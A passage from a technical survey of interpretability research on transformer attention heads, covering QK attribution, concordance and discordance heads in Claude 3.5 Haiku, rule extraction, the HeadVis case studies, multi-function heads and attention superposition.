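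Scaling the output of one concordance or discordance head could also reverse the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect. Switching "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took larger changes to their output than switching "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear conflict is enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 just because the answer is far too large.

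The same heads also respond to arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. At "23", the query contains features for numbers separated by 5. These match the "5" in the first prompt, which raises the concordance heads' score and lowers the discordance heads' score. The "6" in the second prompt has the opposite effect. The model seems to recognise that 18 and 23 are five apart without first calculating the sum. Kamath and colleagues describe attention patterns and feature pairs for this example but no intervention, so the evidence is weaker than for the banana example.

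A further check doesn't depend on the autoencoder. The eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ are mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads. If $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and both the destination and the source have the hidden state $v$, then the unscaled score is

$$v^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v = \lambda\, \lVert v \rVert^2$$

A positive $\lambda$ therefore raises the attention score for a shared direction, and a negative $\lambda$ lowers it. One would expect this if concordance heads respond to shared properties and discordance heads respond to mismatches.

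Independent researchers had found related heads in open models. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four Qwen, Llama and Phi models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The prompts contained a simple sum and a conclusion, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", and the models had to judge whether the solution was valid. Consistency heads in the lower to middle layers checked whether the numbers matched on the surface, and patching a few of these heads was enough to control the verdict.

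The models checked the solution before they had fully calculated the sum, which they did mainly in higher layers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from higher layers to lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors. So in these models, too, judging an answer and calculating it are separate processes. But noticing that 13 and 16 differ is simpler than noticing that 18 and 23 are five apart, so the consistency heads aren't necessarily the same kind as the heads in Claude.

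### What the feature pairs leave out

QK attribution explains attention scores, but a head's behaviour depends on attention weights, and the weight on each position also depends on the scores of all the others. A pair of features that added 4 to the score of every position in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt would top the list for "Sue", ahead of the 3.0 from the token match, without changing the weights. A pair that lowers the scores of other names could be crucial without appearing in the list for "Sue". Kamath and colleagues can calculate such effects, but they have to find them by hand.

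Models such as Llama rotate queries and keys according to position, so the formula also needs an adjustment for each distance between two tokens.

The case studies cover a handful of prompts, each chosen because an earlier graph left something unexplained. Kamath and colleagues name the heads for what they do in those prompts and expect them to have other roles elsewhere. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights aren't public. The interventions make the individual explanations convincing, but the case studies don't establish how common these kinds of match are. Kamath and colleagues also don't compare heads at different depths, so their results don't support or undermine the idea that attention becomes more conceptual in later layers.

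### Turning feature pairs into rules

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for general rules instead of explanations of single prompts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small. For each output feature, they searched for pairs of input features that make the head attend to a source and produce that output. They describe three kinds of rule:

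- *Skip-gram rules.* One pattern followed later by another activates the feature. A feature in the first layer responds to "if" followed later by "then".
- *Absence rules.* A distractor suppresses the feature. Another feature responds to web addresses that end in "com", but much less if the text contains "twitter".
- *Counting rules.* The feature depends on how often something occurs. A feature of head 0.10 tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times.

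Absence rules follow from softmax. In the second example, "twitter" takes attention away from the start of the web address, and what the head copies from "twitter" doesn't activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues inserted a distractor one to four times into texts that normally activate a first-layer feature, and the feature became weaker with each copy. They point out that such rules are hard to find from examples where a feature is active, since those examples usually lack the distractor. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained a distractor.

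The skip-gram rules were tested for how much they explain by using them to predict whether a feature would be active in a text. About 100 rules per feature described most features well. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it at all.

The rules worked better in early layers than in later ones, where they also needed more terms. In the first layer, each input mostly represents a single token, so simple token patterns can explain much of the attention. The decline could mean that later heads match on more abstract properties, but Friedman and colleagues note that it could also reflect poorer features in those layers. Their method also assumes that a head copies the same property that attracts its attention. This assumption fails for a head that attends to the previous token because of its position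 but copies the information that the token is an adjective.

### Tracing the signals behind an attention weight

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, include the competition between positions from the start. Their method, ACC++, needs no autoencoder. It uses the singular vectors of a head's QK circuit, the same paired directions that Cho and colleagues interpreted, and works in four steps:

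1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a large attention weight between them.
2. Split the hidden states into the outputs of all earlier heads and feed-forward networks.
3. Measure how far each output extends along each singular vector. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Remove the most important signals one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

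The explanation consists of the signals removed in the last step. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most explanations used only one singular direction. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal, and a second test checked whether the description fitted texts with a strong signal better than random texts. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The standard is low, and Franco and colleagues say it only separates meaningful signals from noise.

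Applying the method to the task in which GPT-2 small picks the right name showed that name mover 9.9 receives different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same signal at "to", so the name mover's query at "to" matches its key at "Kelly".

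If the correct name comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", that signal can't identify it, so the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. The attention from "to" to the correct name looks the same in both cases, but the head selects the name for different reasons.

This agrees well with Kissane and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders and altered prompts to find that the same circuit depends on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". Franco and colleagues instead used the model's own matrices and a single run. In Pythia-160M, however, the signals varied more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names.

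Franco and colleagues also traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The heads were largely the same across languages, but some signals were specific to one language. Prompts grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. A head can therefore have the same role in several languages without using exactly the same representation in each. ACC++ doesn't trace signals back through feed-forward networks, so its explanations are incomplete when one of these networks supplies a signal.

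### Isolating one property at a time

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, start from a property that they suspect a head uses. They collect keys that match the query on this property ($k^+$) and keys that don't ($k^-$), while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then calculate

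$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

Suppose that the query in a prompt about fruit is (2, 1), the average key for a fruit is (3, 1) and the average key for anything else is (0, 1). The numbers are invented. Then

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

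The second number in the keys is the same for fruit and everything else, so it cancels. Singular value decomposition of the result gives the direction in the keys that separates fruit from other items, here (1, 0), and the corresponding direction in the queries. Lee and colleagues trained small models on known properties and recovered the right directions as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties apart.

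They applied the method to filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Fruit, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each needed only one direction. This is not very surprising, because queries that ask for the same category are probably much alike, and the calculation always gives a single direction for a fixed query. Better evidence comes from exchanging the category parts of two keys, which moved attention from an item in the requested category to one in another category. Random directions had much less effect. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads also use properties outside these five directions.

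In a second experiment, the prompts listed nine objects and their boxes, such as "the jam is in box Z", and then asked which box contained one of them. A head could find the right box by matching the object's place in the list or its identity. Lee and colleagues isolated each property in nine heads that attended to the right box. Place in the list usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions, and the object's identity 9 or 10.

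Exchanging either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. This resembles the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, where a match on a token and a match on a role each add to the score. Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also split it exactly:

$$s = s_{\text{order}} + s_{\text{identity}} + s_{\text{rest}}$$

In the example head, the object's identity contributed more than its place in the list, although that may be because identity takes up more dimensions. Some of the score remained in the last term. The split also exposed mistakes that the final attention weights can hide, such as the object's place in the list adding to the score for the wrong box. Researchers can use this method to find only the properties they think to test, whereas QK attribution can reveal unexpected ones, such as agreement between a banana and its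 colour.

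## Four Claude 3.5 Haiku heads studied across ordinary text

QK attribution explains why a head attended where it did in one prompt, but the head may behave quite differently in other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) therefore studied four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku over a broad collection of text. HeadVis, Anthropic's interactive tool for examining attention heads, shows passages where a head attends strongly or weakly, the tokens it most often connects, and the pairs of features that contribute to any one attention score.

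Luger and colleagues found that a head's behaviour across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They chose the four heads as instructive cases, so the results don't show how common each kind of behaviour is.

### Induction heads at different depths

Luger and colleagues looked for induction heads by scoring each head on prefix matching, using ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. They found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely.

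This supports the claim that attention becomes more conceptual with depth, at least for induction heads in this model. But Luger and colleagues don't report how many heads of each kind they found, or in which layers. Their score can't test this claim either, because it counts only identical tokens and misses loose matches. The order can also differ in other models, as it did for the translation and literal-copying heads that Olsson and colleagues examined.

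Some of the loose matches paired words in different languages, opposites, or "aunt" and "uncle". Others paired the first items of two lists, which match in position rather than meaning, so a looser match isn't always more conceptual.

One middle-layer head matches by sound. In a poem with a line ending in "dream" and a later line ending in "gleam", it attends from the last piece of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The poem contains no earlier "gleam", so there is no exact match to find. The table compares the main features involved here with those of an ordinary induction head.

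| | Query | Key | What the head copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary induction head | "Current token is X" | "Token after X" | The token after X |
| Rhyme-matching head | "-ea" sound at the end of a line | Line break after an "ee" sound | The line break |

Only the QK circuit is unusual. Once the head has attended to the line break, it copies the break as any induction head would. The head therefore helps the model end the line after the rhyme, rather than choose the rhyming word, since "gleam" is already in the text.

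The label "rhyme head" would also be too narrow, because the same head makes exact matches. For example, from the "'m" in "I'm", it attends to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". The explanation of the rhyme is based only on feature attributions, because Luger and colleagues don't report changing these features to see whether the attention changes.

### An early head with three jobs

Anthropic had already studied one of the four heads in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute the number of characters in each line. The head attends from one line break to the previous one and helps calculate the width of the line between them.

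In ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw this head do two other things as well.

| Job | Example | Attends from → to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line widths | Two successive line breaks | Line break → previous line break |
| Years | 1776, split into "1" and "776" | "776" → "1" |
| Split words | "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | "ability" → "interpret" |

The head might still compute all three jobs in the same way, because tokens that look different to a reader can have similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the queries, the keys and the outputs. The three jobs formed separate clusters in each case, and few examples fell outside them.

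This is good evidence that the head has several functions. But Luger and colleagues use the clusters only to generate hypotheses, because vectors can differ a lot in directions that don't affect the attention score.

When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cutoff they don't explain. The feature attributions suggest a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999, because they pair "current token is 1" with the particular three-digit ending. So a correct explanation of individual examples may not predict what a head does with a new one.

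### From multiple choice to relevant content

Kamath and colleagues found another of the heads through its role in multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the option that carries "correct answer" features. In ordinary text, none of the passages where the head's attention was strongest was a multiple-choice question. Such questions make up a tiny share of text, so a head used only for them would be surprising.

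Luger and colleagues used QK attribution on several kinds of passages, including a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, the key contained features for content the model had marked as relevant, and the query contained features indicating that the model was about to produce that content. The OV circuit then copied it. The researchers conclude that the head generally helps the model repeat something from earlier in the text by identifying which item is about to come up.

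It is harder to say whether this is one job or many similar ones. Different passages involve entirely different features, and principal component analysis gave a single cloud without clusters. Luger and colleagues therefore examined how the head's matrices transform the features. An invented example with three features shows why this helps. Let "correct answer" be (1, 0, 0), "relevant sentiment label" be (0, 1, 0) and "year" be (0, 0, 1), and let the key matrix be

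$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two features have no direction in common, but the matrix turns both into (1, 0). Any query therefore gives them the same score, so the head can't distinguish them when assigning attention. The matrix turns "year" into (0, 1), so the head can still distinguish it from the other two.

The real head does something similar. Its "correct answer" feature started out nearly orthogonal to other features that mark relevant content, but after the key matrix was applied, those were the features most similar to it. The same was true on the query side. By contrast, in the line-width head, the features that interacted most strongly with a year feature were all about years.

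Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest. The description "content marked as relevant" is broad enough to be made to fit many passages after the fact.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

The last head is also in the middle layers, and Luger and colleagues understand it only partly. It mostly connects places, along with some people and sports teams, but often not the ones a reader would connect. In one passage, it attends from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but it doesn't attend to him from "Nets", the team he is best known for.

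This suggested that the head attends to things that don't belong together, so Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to test this. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in the same country, when one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking a city at random would select the foreign one 20% of the time.

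The reason is in the head's matrices. Luger and colleagues calculated queries for countries and keys for cities, subtracted each set's average, and compared the directions of the queries and keys.

| | Country and its own cities | Country and other cities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cosine similarity of query and key | −0.47 | +0.01 |

The hidden states of a country and its own cities have a positive similarity of 0.17 before the head's matrices transform them, so the head reverses the sign. The value for other cities is less informative because subtracting the average makes the queries for all countries add up to zero. If a city's key is strongly opposed to its own country's query, its average similarity to the queries for the many other countries must be slightly above zero.

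The head therefore seems to work more by lowering the scores of matching cities than by raising the scores of foreign ones. Softmax turns this difference into attention to the foreign city. Suppose the four matching cities each score −3 and the foreign one scores 0. Among these five, the foreign city gets a weight of 0.83 and each of the others gets 0.04, even though the foreign city's own score was not raised.

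*The Self Hating Attention Head* describes almost the reverse in GPT-2. Head 1.5 attends from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", and from "red" to other colours, but not to repetitions of the same word. The head is in the model's second layer, so matching by category doesn't require much depth.

### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

One passage seemed to have nothing to do with places that don't belong. From "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the same head attended strongly to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Luger and colleagues traced the connection through an earlier head:

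1. The passage is about a trip to Zambia and mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit.
2. At "a", a head in an earlier layer attends back to "chikumbuso" and writes Zambia features into the residual stream.
3. Later, the passage mentions Ivory Coast, the only other country in it. The hidden state at "Ivory" already contains an Ivory Coast feature, presumably because the context makes "Coast" likely to follow.
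4. The odd-one-out head compares the query at "Ivory" with the key at "a". The Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature contribute more to the score than any other pair, and "a" receives an attention weight of 0.87.

This is K-composition, which also lets an induction head use what a previous-token head wrote. An attention map would show a line between "Ivory" and "a", which have no meaningful relation. The related words are "Ivory" and "chikumbuso", and it takes two heads to connect them. The assumption that a position stands for its word clearly fails here.

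To test the explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places and measured the attention to "a".

| Place in the passage | Attention weight on "a" |
| --- | --- |
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

The head responds to whether the place fits the rest of the passage. But 0.27 is much closer to the value for Zambia than to that for Ivory Coast, so the difference in country explains only part of the original attention. The experiment changed the query but not the Zambia features at "a", and removing those features would test more directly whether they attract the attention.

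In the sentences about cities, the country attended to the odd one out, but in this passage the odd one out does the attending. Luger and colleagues regard both as cases of a broader behaviour that they haven't fully described. Some of the head's strongest examples aren't about places, and others connect places in the same region without an odd one out.

### Several jobs in one head

Researchers assign labels such as "concept head" and "function vector head" by scoring heads on chosen tasks. These scores show that a head does a task, but not that it does only that task, and some heads get both labels. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", and also copy words, complete acronyms and compare numbers.

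Ablation is harder to interpret when a head has several functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing such a head disrupts all of them at once, so the experiment shows that the head is important but not what it does. Comparing several tasks helps, as in Feucht and colleagues' ablations of concept and token heads, but those heads may still have functions that none of the tasks measures.

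A head can respond to several unrelated things and still let later layers distinguish them, because it can write in many directions. A single neuron in a feed-forward network writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. If the line-width head wrote (1, 0) for part of a year and (0, 1) for part of a split word, its output alone would be enough. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the head writes in different directions like this.

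### Jobs spread over several heads

A job may also be spread across heads that are each doing other things, so that no single head reveals it. Researchers call this attention superposition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) showed that it can happen in a toy model. The researchers created five artificial heads with attention patterns $A^h$ and OV circuits $W^h$, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with only two heads:

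$$\hat{A}^{r} = \sum_{h=1}^{5} M_{rh}\, A^h \qquad\qquad \hat{W}^{r} = \sum_{h=1}^{5} M_{rh}\, W^h \qquad\qquad r = 1, 2$$

Training adjusted only the mixing matrix $M$. It arranged the five original heads in a regular geometric pattern, much as networks pack many features into a few dimensions. This tended not to happen when the OV circuits were dense, with mostly nonzero entries. The toy model shows that superposition is possible, but not that language models use it.

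In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues approximated an attention layer of an 18-layer language model with 100,000 features. Each feature could move information using a weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the approximation usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

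They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. In a second test, they trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, which suggests that some jobs are also spread across layers. But both results could partly reflect heads that do the same job in parallel, especially because Jermyn and colleagues chose layers 4 and 10 for their clear induction heads, the clearest in the model.

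Luger and colleagues are more cautious, although the two papers share three authors. They suspect that attention superposition exists but say they have no confirmed example from a real language model. Such an example would be a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together.

Gurnee and colleagues studied the heads that predict line breaks and found sets of about three that detect the approaching end of a line, each most active at a different distance from it. One of these heads gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, and the others resolve the ambiguity. The heads cooperate closely, but each is understandable by itself, so this is a division of labour rather than superposition in the stricter sense.

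### Looking for better units than heads

If heads can have several jobs and share them, a smaller or differently shaped unit might be easier to label. He and colleagues trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, it has about 32,000 units per layer in place of 32 heads, with 128 active at each token. Every unit has its own output direction, and its strength at position $i$ is a single number:

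$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the unit's attention weight and $v_j$ is the number it reads at position $j$.

Many of these units have narrow functions, such as induction for last names or for the word "you". For the sum "36+62=", three units retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and a third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Other units attend to words on a topic, such as the presidency, from all later positions in a sentence.

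About a quarter of the units were spread over several original heads. This doesn't necessarily show superposition in the stricter sense, since the unit for "you" in Pythia is divided almost equally between two heads that are both already induction heads. In automated tests, the units were about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features, and both became harder to interpret in deeper layers.

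*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the model's weights into components without regard to head boundaries. The attention components were interpretable and usually spanned several heads. The behaviours it traces include attention to the previous token and the movement of information from syntactic boundaries. If grammatical behaviour is commonly spread across heads, searching for the single best head for each relation will underestimate how much grammar a layer tracks.

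Luger and colleagues object that smaller units, each with one output direction, break a general ability into many pieces. An ordinary induction head can copy almost any token, so describing it as separate units for "you", last names and thousands of other cases may obscure the simple rule those cases share. They suspect that the answer-selection head, too, is best described as one unit with many dimensions.

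Its matching may then have no short description even in principle. Nobody knows how many pairs of query and key directions a typical job needs. Jermyn and colleagues could not accurately reproduce attention patterns from a reasonably small number of simple pairs. They suspect that the matching is inherently more complex, though their training method may also have been at fault. Likewise, when He and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions available for matching, their replacement performed much worse.

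This is compatible with Franco and colleagues' finding that one pair of directions is often enough to explain a single attention weight. The rhyme in a poem and the repeated "I'm" can each be a simple match, even though the head that makes both takes longer to describe.

Luger and colleagues propose the line-width head as a test for any new method, which should split it into three simpler heads, one each for years, split words and line widths, that together reproduce the original head's output. Researchers outside Anthropic can look for similar cases in open models, because *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) made the HeadVis tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. However, Anthropic's *headvis* code can explain individual attention weights by their features only if a set of features has been trained separately for that model.
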